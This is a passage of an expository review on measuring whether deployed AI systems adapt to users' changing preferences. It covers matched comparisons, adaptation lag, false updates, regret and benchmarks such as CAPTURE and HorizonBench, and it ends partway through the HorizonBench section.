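# Evaluating whether deployed AI systems adapt to changing stakeholder feedback

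## Matching preferences once and responding when they change

The preferences of people who use an artificial intelligence (AI) system, or who are affected by it, can change. A chatbot user who liked long answers may want short ones a few months later, and members of a profession may come to object to automated advice that they accepted a year earlier. Evaluators mostly check whether a system's output matches what people want at the time of the test. A system can pass that check and still keep producing the same output after people stop wanting it.

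*Snapshot match* is agreement between a system's outputs and stakeholders' preferences at one moment. *Responsiveness* is the change in a system's outputs caused by a change in stakeholders' feedback. Responsiveness is difficult to test mainly because the test must show causation, and outputs change for many reasons unrelated to feedback.

A *stakeholder* is anyone whose preferences the system should serve or whom it affects, whether a user, a group of users, an organisation or the public. This includes people who never use the system, such as patients whose referrals a hospital sorts with software. Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reality Check*, a position paper on evaluating AI in real use, that many organisations lack the skills and methods to turn user reviews, requests for redress and other stakeholder feedback into changes in their products. So even clear, detailed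 complaints can lead to no change, for organisational reasons that examining the software would not reveal.

Feedback is either explicit or implicit. *Explicit feedback* is a deliberate signal about what the system did, such as a correction, a rating or a click on "Not interested". *Implicit feedback* is behaviour from which an observer infers a preference, such as skipping a video or rephrasing a request. Implicit feedback is far more plentiful but harder to interpret. A viewer may skip a video because it bores her or because the phone rang, and only boredom would be evidence about what she wants. It therefore takes repeated observation to tell a real preference change from noise. Responsiveness is defined in terms of feedback, so a system that carries on as before when a user silently changes his mind has not been unresponsive. An evaluator has to confirm that the signal reached the system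 before counting a lack of change against it.

### Six periods and three systems

Suppose a stakeholder asks for output X (such as a detailed answer) in periods 1 to 3 and output Y (such as a brief one) in periods 4 to 6. System A always gives X, System B switches from X to Y in period 4, and System C always gives Y.

| Period | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stakeholder wants | X | X | X | Y | Y | Y |
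| System A gives | X | X | X | X | X | X |
| System B gives | X | X | X | Y | Y | Y |
| System C gives | Y | Y | Y | Y | Y | Y |

An evaluator who tests only in period 1 cannot tell A from B, because both give the stakeholder what she wants. Testing only in period 6 would likewise fail to separate B from C. Both give Y, but C never responded to anything; the stakeholder's preference changed to match what C had been doing all along. Asking her how satisfied she is would not help, because if she wants Y and gets it, she has the same reason to be pleased whichever system produced it.

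Averaging over all six periods works somewhat better. B matches in all six, while A and C match in three each. But the average doesn't show why B changed. Suppose that in period 4 the provider released a new version that gives Y to everybody, whatever they have said. This one stakeholder could not tell this system from B, because it would also match in all six periods.

An evaluator can separate them by adding a second stakeholder who wants X throughout and never changes her feedback. B keeps giving her X, whereas the new version switches to Y. A difference-in-differences calculation measures this by comparing how much the share of outputs that are Y changes for each stakeholder after period 4. Under B, the share rises from 0 to 1 for the stakeholder who changed her feedback and stays at 0 for the other, so the difference between the two changes is 1. Under the new version, it rises from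 0 to 1 for both, so the difference is 0.

A test of responsiveness needs at least two points in time and a comparison in which the feedback did not change. The cleanest version is a *matched comparison*, in which two users or accounts share a history and differ only in the feedback they then give. The unchanged account also exposes any *false update*, a change in the system's behaviour when the relevant preference has not changed. A system that switched its style every few weeks regardless of feedback would look responsive to an evaluator who followed only people who had asked for a change.

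System B is idealised in that it switches in the same period as the stakeholder. A real system would need at least one piece of feedback before switching, and usually more, and this delay is called the *adaptation lag*.

### Congruence and responsiveness in political science

Political scientists faced this problem long before chatbots existed, when they studied how well governments represent the public. They call a match between the two *congruence*. Louwerse and Andeweg (2020), in *Measuring representation*, treat congruence as static, the distance between citizens and representatives at a given point in time, and responsiveness as a dynamic process in which representatives may react when voters' preferences change.

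Christopher Achen's 1978 article "Measuring Representation" is an early source for treating agreement and responsiveness as separate quantities. The idea fits in one line of notation. Let P* be the policy that a public wants and P the policy it gets, both on the same scale:

P = a + bP* + e

The slope b measures how much more policy a public gets when it wants more. The constant a is a standing bias in one direction, and e is everything else that affects policy. Perfect agreement requires a = 0, b = 1 and e = 0. A representative with a slope of exactly 1 can still sit a fixed distance to the left of every constituency, which makes her fully responsive in this sense but never congruent. However, when a researcher fits the line to many districts at one moment, b describes differences between districts, and no one in the data needs to have changed their mind.

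Stimson, Mackuen and Erikson (1995), in *Dynamic Representation*, treated representation as a process in which public opinion changes and policy follows. This can happen because elections replace officeholders or because officeholders anticipate the next election and adjust. Using several indicators of policy activity for the House, the Senate, the presidency and the Supreme Court, they found that policy responded to shifts in American opinion in all four institutions, though the amount and mechanism varied.

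In the same year Wlezien (1995), in *The Public as Thermostat*, drew attention to the signal itself. American surveys ask whether the government spends too much, too little or about the right amount on, say, defence. The answer is relative to current spending. If R is the public's appetite for more, then R = P* − P, and over time

ΔR = ΔP* − ΔP

where Δ means the change from one year to the next. The appetite for more can fall because people now want less, or because they have just received more. Wlezien compared annual survey answers with congressional appropriations for defence and for five social programmes, and found that support for further spending went down after appropriations rose and up after they fell. The public behaved like a thermostat, which stops calling for heat once the room is warm. A companion article on American defence spending, Wlezien (1996), in *Dynamics of Representation*,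 again separates correspondence between preferences and policy from policymakers' response to changes in preferences.

The thermostat example applies directly to AI systems. A user might want answers of about 100 words but get 300. He clicks "shorter" several times until the answers are down to 100 words, then stops. His feedback has changed even though he still wants the same length. An evaluator would be wrong to conclude that he changed his mind, and the system would be wrong to drift back to 300 words because he stopped complaining.

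*"Congruence" and "Responsiveness" in the Study of Representation* (Matsusaka, 2025) argues that matching preferences at one time and responding when they change are not related closely enough for a measure of one to serve for both. Suppose the minimum wage is $11 and citizens prefer $10, but their preference then rises to $11. A government that responds dollar for dollar raises the wage to $12, moving it away from what citizens now want. A government that does nothing matches their new preference exactly, but only by luck, like System C.

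Matsusaka also compared 4,192 real roll-call votes by state legislators, on 33 laws that opponents later forced to a referendum, with the majority view in each legislator's district on the same law. Legislators voted with their district's majority 66 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from coin tosses. Across the whole sample, a one-point rise in public support went with a 1.08-point rise in the chance of a yes vote, which looks like excellent responsiveness. But when he computed this slope and the agreement rate separately for each of the 66 pairs of law and chamber, higher slopes did not go with higher agreement. His slopes compare districts at one time, so they don't show how legislators behave after opinion shifts. The minimum-wage example does address such shifts, and it requires only a starting bias. An evaluator who finds that an AI system moved in the right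 direction by the right amount still has to check whether its resulting behavior matches what stakeholders want.

AI evaluators have one advantage over political scientists, which is that they can open two accounts with a chatbot and decide what to say from each. A political scientist cannot assign new opinions to half the electorate and watch what Congress does, and so can never quite rule out that a third factor changed both opinion and policy.

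### Where a deployed system can change

Stimson and colleagues' two mechanisms, new people in office and the same people changing course, have rough counterparts in AI systems. A provider can replace the model, or the same model can behave differently because it has new information about the user. The provider can also rewrite the model's rules. These changes happen at very different speeds. The figures that follow are order-of-magnitude estimates inferred from how each kind of change works, and individual products will differ.

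Feedback can take effect fastest within the current conversation. A language model, the program behind a chatbot, produces each reply from text that includes the user's earlier messages, so a correction can take effect in the next reply, within seconds. The correction is lost when the conversation ends unless the product has a stored memory, meaning notes or past messages that the software saves and adds to later conversations. Stored feedback takes effect in the next session, typically hours or days later. Many recommendation systems similarly feed a user's latest clicks into a model that itself stays fixed. In all these cases, the change affects only that user's outputs.

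Changing the trained model takes longer. To adjust the numerical parameters that determine its behaviour, a provider has to gather feedback from many people, train on it, check the result and release a new version. This usually takes weeks or months for a large language model. Operators of recommendation systems often have smaller models and a constant supply of new clicks, so some can retrain daily or more often. One person's feedback has very little effect on the new version, which goes to everyone, including people who liked the old one.

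The provider can also change its rules, which include the standing instructions it adds to every conversation, its content policies, and the weight it gives to different signals when ranking items. An engineer can edit an instruction in an afternoon, but people first have to notice the complaints, agree on what they mean and decide to act. That may take days in an emergency and months or years for a published policy. Rule changes are often the main route for stakeholders who are not users, such as the patient with the hospital referral, who has no conversation with the software and leaves no clicks.

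How long a test runs therefore limits what it can find. If a system ignores a correction for an hour, the evaluator learns that the conversation had no effect, but not whether the provider will act on a thousand such corrections next quarter. A test that runs for months can detect a change but may not identify its cause. If a user asks for short answers in March and gets them in June, the reason could be stored memory, a new model, or a new instruction unrelated to her request. Schwartz and colleagues list unstable versioning of models among the obstacles to reproducing results in machine learning. It is a serious problem for tests of responsiveness, because an unannounced release during the test can look exactly like adaptation.

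Two matched accounts on the same service normally share the model and the rules, so if they start to behave differently after their feedback diverges, the difference probably comes from the conversation or the memory. Matched accounts can't detect a response in the model or the rules, because both accounts receive it together. To detect those responses, an evaluator needs another comparison in which the feedback stayed the same, such as topics that nobody complained about, or a region or customer group with its own version of the product. These comparisons are weaker because a new model changes many things at once, and some of those changes may affect the topics that nobody mentioned.

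### The argument against one-off tests of personalised agents

Much of the current interest in testing whether AI systems respond to changing preferences concerns personalised agents. These are programs built on language models that learn a person's tastes and act on them, for instance by finding products to buy. Kaur, Dammu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Static Evaluation* that the usual tests are the wrong kind for such agents.

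Kaur and colleagues start their argument from the history of search engines. In the Cranfield paradigm, from around 1960, the people who needed the information also judged whether the documents were relevant. Later evaluators gave the judging to someone else, and more recently to a language model. Each step made testing cheaper and moved it further from the person who needed the information. The standard scores, such as precision (the share of returned items that are relevant), work well for a fixed query and a fixed user profile. Kaur and colleagues object that these scores do not detect some failures of an agent that works with someone for months. The agent may miss a drift in preferences, forget feedback between sessions, or keep applying outdated feedback.

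The proposed test has three components. Language models would act as *simulated users*, playing people with assigned preferences that change over time. The agent would learn these preferences through a structured interview, modelled on the questions a reference librarian asks a visitor. Evaluators would score the agent across several sessions and tasks to see whether it improves.

To show how this might look, they built a shopping case from a dataset of Amazon purchases and reviews. They created 120 simulated shoppers, 60 women and 60 men, each with an age, occupation, interests and price sensitivity. Each shopper talked to a shopping agent in one session and returned for a related purchase in a second, where the agent also received what it had learned in the first. A further task within the second session required the agent to apply the shopper's earlier preferences without asking new questions.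 A language model playing the shopper then rated the recommendations from 1 to 5. Relevance averaged 4.63 in the first session, 4.45 in the second and 4.75 in the further task, while novelty stayed near 3 throughout.

The six-period example gives reason to doubt that these scores are evidence of adaptation, as Kaur and colleagues take them to be. The scores are three snapshots, and the study had no comparison agent without access to the first session, so we can't tell how much of the 4.45 is due to earlier feedback. The study also didn't really test a change of mind, because the shoppers returned with a new errand but the published template for their instructions has no provision for changing their tastes between sessions. GPT-4o-mini ran both sides of the conversation and also did the rating, which may have inflated the scores.

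The transcripts are more informative than the averages. One shopper, who had asked for a fragrance-free moisturiser for sensitive skin in the first session, returned wanting a tinted moisturiser with light coverage. The agent offered three healing or barrier ointments, none of them tinted, and it had already recommended the first. Another shopper asked for magnesium supplements, and the agent's third suggestion was a sticker of keyboard shortcuts, which it justified by his earlier interest in electronics. (The article's discussion of the magnesium session describes different products from the ones in its transcripts, and the article counts the first shopper as a success, so the episodes are best taken as illustrations.) They still fit Kaur and colleagues' conclusion that an agent can remember feedback accurately and apply it where it no longer belongs. Such an agent would score well on a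 test that measured only memory.

Other work supports their general point. *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, describes human preferences as often implicit and still evolving during interaction, and lists adaptivity among the things to evaluate, along with effectiveness, generalisation, robustness and risk. *AdaptArena* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate websites on a user's behalf, accepts that the ideal test would follow an agent and a user over an extended period, but rejects it because of cost, scale and reproducibility, since no two long interactions run the same way. It uses recorded histories instead. Its designers first collect interactions in which the user's preferences are explicit, then give the agent that history and a new task from which they have removed every statement of preference, and check whether the agent works out what the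 user would want.

Testing an agent on recorded user histories takes fewer resources, and anyone can repeat it. With one history per user, the test measures whether the agent can infer a preference from that history, which is closer to matching preferences once than to responding when they change. But recorded histories are easy to edit, so an evaluator could make two copies of one history, change only the feedback near the end of the second, and give both to the same agent with the same new task. Any consistent difference in what the agent did would be a response to that feedback.

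## How responsiveness is measured

A matched comparison takes readings from two accounts, one whose feedback changed and one whose feedback stayed the same. An evaluator can use these readings to calculate how large the system's response was, how soon it came and how long it lasted. To measure how often the system changes when it shouldn't, the evaluator also needs cases in which the user's preference didn't change. A system can do well on some of these measures and badly on others, so a single score isn't enough to determine whether it is responsive.

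### The response effect

The *response effect* is the outcome under unchanged feedback minus the outcome under changed feedback. If U(t) is the outcome at reading t for the account with unchanged feedback, and C(t) is the outcome for the account with changed feedback, then

E(t) = U(t) − C(t)

In this invented series of readings, two accounts on a video service share a history, and boxing videos make up 40 percent of each account's recommendations. After the first reading, one user starts clicking "Not interested" on boxing videos, while the other carries on as before.

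| Reading | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing share, unchanged feedback (%) | 40 | 38 | 39 | 37 | 38 |
| Boxing share, changed feedback (%) | 40 | 30 | 20 | 12 | 10 |
| Response effect (points) | 0 | 8 | 19 | 25 | 28 |

By the fifth reading, the clicks have reduced the boxing share by 28 percentage points. Comparing the second account only with its own past would overstate the reduction as 30 points, because the other account's share fell by 2 points without those clicks.

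The effect comes out positive here because the user does not want boxing. When the user wants more of something, such as brief answers, the evaluator reverses the subtraction.

One pair of accounts is rarely enough. The unchanged account varies between 37 and 40 percent even though its feedback stays the same, so a difference of 2 or 3 points between two accounts could easily be noise. Evaluators usually run many pairs and average the results. Including some pairs in which neither user changes anything also helps, because they show how far apart two identically treated accounts drift.

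The evaluator should define the outcome before the test starts. If she counts only videos from the channels the user clicked on, a service could score well while replacing them with boxing videos from other channels.

### Adaptation lag

The adaptation lag is the time or number of interactions before the effect reaches a set share of its final size. With the share set at one half,

lag = the first t at which E(t) ≥ ½ × E(final)

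The final effect in the invented series is 28 points, so the halfway mark is 14. The effect is 8 points at the second reading and 19 at the third, so it passes that mark by the third reading, two intervals after the clicking began. A stricter threshold of 90 percent would require 25.2 points. The fourth reading, at 25, is just below that, so the lag doubles to four intervals. Evaluators who use different thresholds can therefore report quite different lags for the same system.

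Lag is measured relative to the system's own final effect, so a weak response can look fast, and the lag means little without the size of the effect. For example, a service whose effect went 0, 1, 2, 2, 2 would reach half its final effect at the second reading, earlier than the service in the table.

When a preference changes gradually, there is no single moment from which to measure a system's lag, so plotting the gap between the estimated and true preference over time is more informative than quoting one lag. *PREFER* (2026), a study of personalised summaries of product reviews, moved a simulated user's interest steadily from one aspect of a product to another over a fixed window, and compared the system's estimate of that interest with the true value throughout. Both versions of the system lagged because feedback arrived only after each interaction. One version recovered less well after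 the shift, apparently because it kept relying on the evidence it had selected early.

Evaluators measuring response time also have to decide what the system must do to count as having responded. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026), a survey of memory in AI agents, lists the delay in detecting a change, the number of steps to recovery and how long old errors continue. These measures can give different results for the same system. The survey cites evidence that models can state that a fact has changed and still answer based on the old one.

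Dey, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty*, found a similar gap for preferences. They tested eight language models on simulated conversations in which a preference was established, uncertain or revised. After a revision, the models picked an acceptable reply from four candidates 83.5 percent of the time. Two of the four were acceptable, so guessing would give 50 percent. When the models wrote their own replies, only 47.9 percent were acceptable. A panel of language models did the grading and agreed substantially with human annotators. An evaluator timing how long a system takes to adapt should therefore wait until it gives a short answer, rather than stop when it says "Noted, you prefer short answers now", because the replies that follow may not change.

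Some users change their minds more than once. *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (2026) changes which group of software tools an agent can rely on several times in one run. It records the share of the agent's calls that go to the right group after each change, then multiplies these shares together. An agent with shares of 0.9 after each of three changes scores 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73. An agent that follows the first two changes perfectly and ignores the third scores 0, although its average share is 0.67. The test concerns reliable tools, not preferences, but multiplying scores in the same way would catch an assistant that adapts to its user once and then stops adapting.

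### Persistence after the feedback stops

*Persistence* is how far the response lasts once the user stops giving feedback. A simple measure is the effect s readings later as a share of the effect at the time the feedback stopped:

P(s) = E(stop + s) / E(stop)

Suppose the user in the invented series stops clicking after the fifth reading. Over the next three readings, her boxing share rises to 14, 20 and 24 percent, while the other account stays at 38. The effect falls from 28 points to 24, 18 and 14, so persistence is 86, 64 and 50 percent. The other account has to keep running because a general rise in boxing videos would otherwise look like forgetting.

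*Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) tests agents with simulated users in four phases. The agent first learns a user's preferences with feedback, then faces new tasks with only its memory and no feedback. Next, the user's preferences change and the agent learns again with feedback. The last phase tests whether the agent has kept the new preferences after the corrections end. Because there is only one test after each learning phase, the design shows whether a response outlasts the feedback but not how quickly it would fade.

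More persistence is not always better. If a user asks for brief answers because she is about to board a plane, the request should lapse the same day. *CAPTURE* (Hossain, Shayoni and Morol, 2026) describes an assistant memory system of the same name that sorts what it learns about a user into stable, contextual and transient layers. The system's confidence in each item decays unless something confirms it, at base rates of 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5 per day respectively. At these rates alone, confidence would halve in about 69 days for a stable preference, 7 days for a contextual one and 1.4 days for a transient one, though the system also adjusts the decay using the user's history. A test that required every adaptation to last a month would penalize this design for correctly dropping short-lived preferences. Before scoring persistence, an evaluator therefore has to decide how long each simulated preference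 should hold.

### False updates

None of the measures so far penalises a system for changing too readily. Imagine that a user gives 100 signals that look like a change of mind, of which 20 are real and 80 are noise. A system that changes at every signal follows all 20 real changes with no delay, so it gets a large response effect and the shortest possible lag. It also makes 80 changes that nobody wanted. The *false-update rate* exposes it:

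false-update rate = changes in behaviour when the preference had not changed / occasions on which the preference had not changed

A system that reacts to every signal responds to all 80 false ones, a rate of 100 percent. A more cautious system might follow 16 of the 20 real changes and react to 8 of the 80 false signals, a rate of 10 percent. It misses a fifth of the real changes, but two-thirds of its responses are right, compared with one-fifth for the system that reacts to everything. The proportion of noise matters a lot, and Hossain and colleagues found that roughly seven in ten events in their simulated conversations carried no information about preferences.

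They compared CAPTURE with simpler kinds of memory on 480 simulated conversations. Some of these contained real changes of preference. Others contained sarcasm, typing errors and weak evidence that should have changed nothing, and a further group contained false statements that an attacker had planted in documents. These are some of the results:

| Memory | Followed real changes | False updates | Lag (lower is faster) |
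|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 0.0% | n/a |
| Fixed summary of the user | 62.8% | 25.4% | 7.2 |
| Favours recent statements | 85.7% | 41.2% | 2.8 |
| CAPTURE | 83.5% | 8.9% | 3.4 |

The memory that favours recent statements follows slightly more real changes than CAPTURE and does so faster, but it makes more than four times as many false updates. It would rank best if the table left out the third column. The assistant with no memory, in the first row, makes no false updates because it never updates at all. The data are simulated, and Hossain and colleagues generated both the conversations that trained CAPTURE and those that tested it, so the ranking of methods is more trustworthy than the percentages.

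One way to stop a system scoring well through sheer caution or sheer eagerness is to combine the two rates. *Probing Stability-Plasticity Tradeoffs in Agent Memory through Cognitive Experimental Paradigms* (2026) defines *plasticity* as accuracy where the system should accept an update and *stability* as accuracy where it should keep what it has. It then takes their harmonic mean:

balance = 2 × plasticity × stability / (plasticity + stability)

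A system that always updates has a plasticity of 1 and a stability of 0, so its balance is 0, whereas an ordinary average would be 0.5. With stability taken as 1 minus the false-update rate, the figures in the table above give a balance of 0.70 for the memory that favours recent statements and 0.87 for CAPTURE. These scores are rough because Hossain and colleagues measured false updates in the system's memory and real ones in its replies. A combined score also treats the two errors as equally bad, but often they aren't, since ignoring a patient's new allergy, for example, would be far worse than asking her about it twice.

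The tradeoff has a mathematical limit. Hossain and colleagues considered any rule that decides whether to accept an update by looking at only two things, how long ago the user last confirmed the old preference and which channel the new statement came through. They proved that

(share of false signals accepted) + (share of real changes rejected) ≥ 1 − δ

where δ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how different the real changes and the false signals look on those two features. If δ is 0.6, the two error rates add up to at least 0.4, so a rule that rejects only 10 percent of real changes must accept at least 30 percent of false ones. If δ is 0, the real and false signals look identical and no rule beats tossing a coin. Their proof concerns attackers who imitate a real change as closely as they can, but the inequality is a standard one in statistics and applies to ordinary noise as well. A different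 threshold can only exchange one error for the other. Reducing both requires more information, for example from the rest of the user's history.

The system can also ask the user instead of guessing. Hossain and colleagues show that asking is better when the annoyance of a question, measured in errors, plus the chance of a wrong answer is less than the system's chance of error without asking. For example, if one question is as annoying as a twentieth of an error and the user answers wrongly 5 percent of the time, asking is as bad as 0.10 errors on average. If the system would be wrong 20 percent of the time without asking, guessing results in 0.20 errors on average, so asking is better.

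Replies that ask the user a question are hard to score because they neither update nor refuse to update. In the study by Dey and colleagues, people chose between possible replies to 500 conversations. When the user had revised a preference, people chose a reply that simply adopted the new one only 26.2 percent of the time. Replies that checked with the user, offered a choice or asked for more information were each chosen between 20 and 25 percent of the time, and replies that acted on the old preference 6.2 percent. An evaluator who records only "updated" or "not updated" would mark most of the replies people chose as failures.

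A system can also respond correctly to feedback but apply the change too broadly. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) tested how well four memory systems learn how a user wants an assistant to behave. A file-based memory captured changes in preference better than the other systems, but it still failed to limit each preference to the situations where it applied. A test that covers only the situation in which the user gave the feedback would miss this kind of false update. The survey of agent memory therefore recommends asking matched questions before and after the change, including some about things that did not change.

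### Static and dynamic regret

*Regret* is the difference between what a system achieved and what it could have achieved. It comes in two forms, which differ in what they compare the system with. If u(a, t) is the value to the stakeholder of response a in period t, and a(t) is the response the system gave, then

static regret = (highest total any single fixed response could earn) − Σ u(a(t), t)

dynamic regret = Σ [(highest value any response could earn in period t) − u(a(t), t)]

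where Σ means the sum over all periods. Static regret compares the system with the best response that never changes. In dynamic regret the comparison can change every period, so it follows the stakeholder's preferences.

In the opening example, the stakeholder wanted X for three periods and then Y for three. Suppose a system earns one point each time its response matches what the stakeholder wants. Always giving X or always giving Y would earn 3 points, the most any fixed response can earn. Switching from X to Y when the stakeholder does would earn 6.

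| System | Points | Static regret | Dynamic regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, always X | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| B, switches in period 4 | 6 | −3 | 0 |
| B, switches in period 5 | 5 | −2 | 1 |
| C, always Y | 3 | 0 | 3 |

System A never responds to anything, yet its static regret is 0, the same as if it had chosen perfectly among fixed responses. Dynamic regret charges it for all three periods in which it ignored the change. The third row gives B a lag of one period, which costs it a dynamic regret of 1. (Static regret can be negative because a system that changes may do better than any fixed response.)

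Dynamic regret alone does not measure responsiveness, because it does not account for cause. The provider's new version that gave Y to everybody from period 4 would also have a dynamic regret of 0. A system with a larger response effect can even have higher regret. In the minimum-wage example, the government that responds dollar for dollar has a dynamic regret of $2, because it is $1 off both before and after the change, while the government that does nothing has a dynamic regret of only $1.

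Regret also requires the evaluator to know what the best response would have been, which is easy in a simulation and hard with real people. Hossain and colleagues handled this by having every memory system rank the same 32 candidate replies and scoring the rankings with a separate model trained to predict what users would value. Average regret after a change of preference was 0.44 without memory, 0.30 for the memory that favours recent statements and 0.27 for CAPTURE. A system told the user's true preferences still had an average regret of 0.08, so knowing the preferences did not eliminate errors in choosing between replies.

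Most of the theory comes from *bandit problems*, in which a program repeatedly chooses among options and learns only from the results of its own choices. In a *dueling bandit*, it picks two options each time and learns which one the user prefers, as when a chatbot shows two answers and asks which is better. *Optimal and Efficient Dynamic Regret Algorithms for Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits* (Saha and Gupta, 2021) gives algorithms for users whose preferences change. Their dynamic regret, the total shortfall from choosing the best option in every round, grows no faster than √(SKT), apart from constants and logarithmic factors, where S is the number of effective switches in preference, K the number of options and T the number of rounds. With 10 options and 10,000 rounds, √(SKT) is about 316 (0.03 per round) for one switch and 1,581 (0.16 per round) for 25. Even a well-designed system should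 therefore do worse when a user's preferences change more often, so an evaluator should not compare the regret of two systems whose users changed their minds at different rates.

A test of responsiveness needs preference changes large enough to change which response is best. If a user goes from strongly preferring brief answers to slightly preferring them, brief answers are still best for her, and a system that doesn't adapt does no worse. *ANACONDA* (2022) points out that counting every preference change is a pessimistic measure of difficulty, and that assuming a system knows the number of changes in advance is highly impractical. *When Can We Track Significant Preference Shifts in Dueling Bandits?* (2023) likewise treats the count of all changes as a weaker measure.

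The same idea applies directly to recommendation systems. *Enhancing Bandit Algorithms with LLMs for Time-varying User Preferences in Streaming Recommendations* (2026) compares the true reward of the best available item at each moment with the reward of the item the system recommended, and adds up the differences over time.

### Training on preferences that drift

Providers often train language models by *preference optimisation*, using pairs of answers in which someone has marked the better one. A common method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the other while keeping the model close to a reference version. DPO treats all the pairs as equally current. If people's preferences changed while the provider was collecting the pairs, the older pairs look like mistakes in the data, and if most of the pairs are old, the model learns the old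 preference.

Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, proposed giving older pairs less weight. A pair from time t, used to train a model for the present time T, gets the weight

γ^(T − t − 1)

where γ is a number between 0 and 1. In several of their tests γ was 0.95 and the data covered 100 time steps. The newest pairs then have a weight of 1, pairs 14 steps older count about half as much, and the oldest count less than 1 percent.

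To test this, the researchers needed data in which they knew how preferences had changed. In one experiment they took survey answers on global issues and shifted them gradually from American opinion to German, Japanese or Brazilian opinion. They trained a Llama 2 model on the first 100 steps and checked how often it ranked pairs of answers in line with the final opinions. The weighted method was right more than 60 percent of the time, compared with about 55 percent for standard methods. In other experiments preferences changed suddenly, and the advantage reached 20 percent when most preferences had recently reversed. Where preferences had not changed, the weighted method did as well as the standard one, even though it discounts old data.

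Son and colleagues also prove a bound on regret, but they compare the trained model with the best model for present preferences only at the present time, whereas dynamic regret as defined above also counts earlier periods. In period 6 of the opening example, A's regret by their measure would be one point and B's and C's would be zero, so the measure, like any snapshot test, could not tell B from C. It suits their purpose because they train a model once on past data and then deploy it unchanged. Their method can bring a model up to date for its release, but the model will not respond to anything that happens afterwards.

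Preference drift increases the amount of data needed to tighten the bound. The bound shrinks with the fourth root of the number of pairs, so halving it takes 16 times as much data. Bounds for standard methods that assume fixed preferences typically shrink with the square root, so halving them takes only four times as much. The bound also grows with the square root of total drift.

A more recent method, from *ATLAS* (Jeon, Sullivan and colleagues, 2026), does use cumulative dynamic regret, the sum over all rounds of the model's shortfall from the best policy in that round. The method addresses the problem that the reference version in DPO can go out of date and hold the model back. It trains the model in phases and replaces the reference when a candidate scores better without departing too far from the current one. The paper splits regret into learning error and a bias caused by the reference.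 This split can help diagnose whether a model lags because it has too little new data or because its training ties it to an old version of itself.

Jeon and colleagues say that their analysis describes an idealised bandit problem and gives no guarantee for training a full language model. Their experiments used automatic scores on tasks such as route planning, rather than human preferences, to decide which answer in each pair was better. The results are evidence about whether a training method can follow a changing target. They can't show whether a provider collects new feedback and retrains on it, because that depends on the provider rather than the algorithm.

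### Measures for groups

A system usually serves many people, and they don't all change their minds together. *PEARL* (2026) simulated a case in which three-quarters of users reversed their preferences over the first three rounds of learning and the rest kept theirs. The average reward fell sharply during the change. Under the PEARL method it then climbed from 0.589 to 0.641, finishing 3.6 points ahead of a greedy method, which always picks whatever currently looks best. However, this average can rise even if the system gets worse for the users who kept their preferences, as long as it improves enough for those who changed. Separate figures for the two groups would show the response effect among users who changed and any false updates among those who didn't.

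One decision often has to serve people who want different things. In *Pluralistic Alignment Over Time*, Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith (2024) argue that a system may satisfy such a group only by satisfying different members at different times, which they call *temporal pluralism*. They propose a score with three parts. A *status function* records how well things have gone so far for each stakeholder, a *filter* selects which points in time to consider, and an *aggregation function* combines the statuses at those points into one number.

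Suppose an assistant books four dinners for two friends with different favourite restaurants. Each friend's status is the number of dinners so far at their favourite. The filter selects the counts after dinners 2 and 4, and the aggregation function multiplies them all.

| Order of restaurants | Counts after dinner 2 | Counts after dinner 4 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-2-1-2 | 1 and 1 | 2 and 2 | 1 × 1 × 2 × 2 = 4 |
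| 1-1-2-2 | 2 and 0 | 2 and 2 | 2 × 0 × 2 × 2 = 0 |

Both friends get two dinners they like under either order. If the filter used only the counts after dinner 4, both orders would tie at 2 × 2 = 4. The counts after dinner 2 show that, under one order, the second friend has had no dinners they like, and multiplying by that zero makes the score zero. Adding the counts would not separate the two orders, since both add up to 6.

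Klassen and colleagues call the measure *long-term* if it is calculated only at the end, *periodic* if it is calculated at regular intervals, and *anytime* if it is calculated after every step. They warn that a high anytime score may be impossible. It always is in this example, because only one friend has had a favourite meal after the first dinner, so the product is 0 whatever the assistant does next. Choosing an interval therefore involves judging how long someone can reasonably be made to wait.

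The score measures whether satisfaction was fairly spread over time. It is relevant to responsiveness only if the status function uses each stakeholder's current preferences. Suppose the second friend decides after dinner 2 that he now likes restaurant 1 as much as his companion does, and no longer cares for restaurant 2. An assistant that ignores this change books 1-2-1-2 as planned, while a responsive assistant books 1-2-1-1. If the evaluator uses his original preference, the unresponsive assistant scores 4 and the responsive one scores 3. If she judges each dinner by what he wanted at the time, the unresponsive assistant still scores 4, because he happens to enjoy dinner 3, but the responsive one scores 1 × 1 × 3 × 3 = 9. An evaluator who never updated her record of what people want would therefore wrongly rank the unresponsive assistant higher.

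Even when the score is based on current preferences, a 9 does not prove that the assistant responded to feedback, since it might have booked 1-2-1-1 whatever the second friend said. Only a matched comparison would show whether the friend's feedback changed the booking.

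## Tests with simulated users who never state the change

An evaluator can score a system's response to a changed preference only if she knows when the preference changed. Real conversations rarely record this. If a user asks for long answers in March and short ones in June, he may have changed his mind in April or on the day he asked, or he may just be in a hurry. Researchers can avoid this problem by first deciding what a simulated user wants on each date, then having a language model write conversations that such a user might have had.

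This method can also test how a system handles very indirect feedback. For example, a user might mention a new job without commenting on the assistant's answers, though the job may have changed what she wants from them. Such a remark is weak implicit feedback, so an assistant that ignores it is less clearly unresponsive than one that ignores a complaint.

### How HorizonBench builds a question

*HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) is a test of this kind that uses 360 simulated users, each with about six months of conversations. The version dated 19 November 2026 has 4,245 questions.

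Each simulated user has a hidden state, a list of current preferences that the model under test never sees. One preference might be how to structure replies that offer emotional support, with possible values such as storytelling or a step-by-step plan. Only life events can change the state, and each has a 15 percent chance of doing so, a rate that Li and colleagues set using a 13-week survey of real people. When a change occurs, a language model writes the event and gives two to five connected preferences clearly different values.

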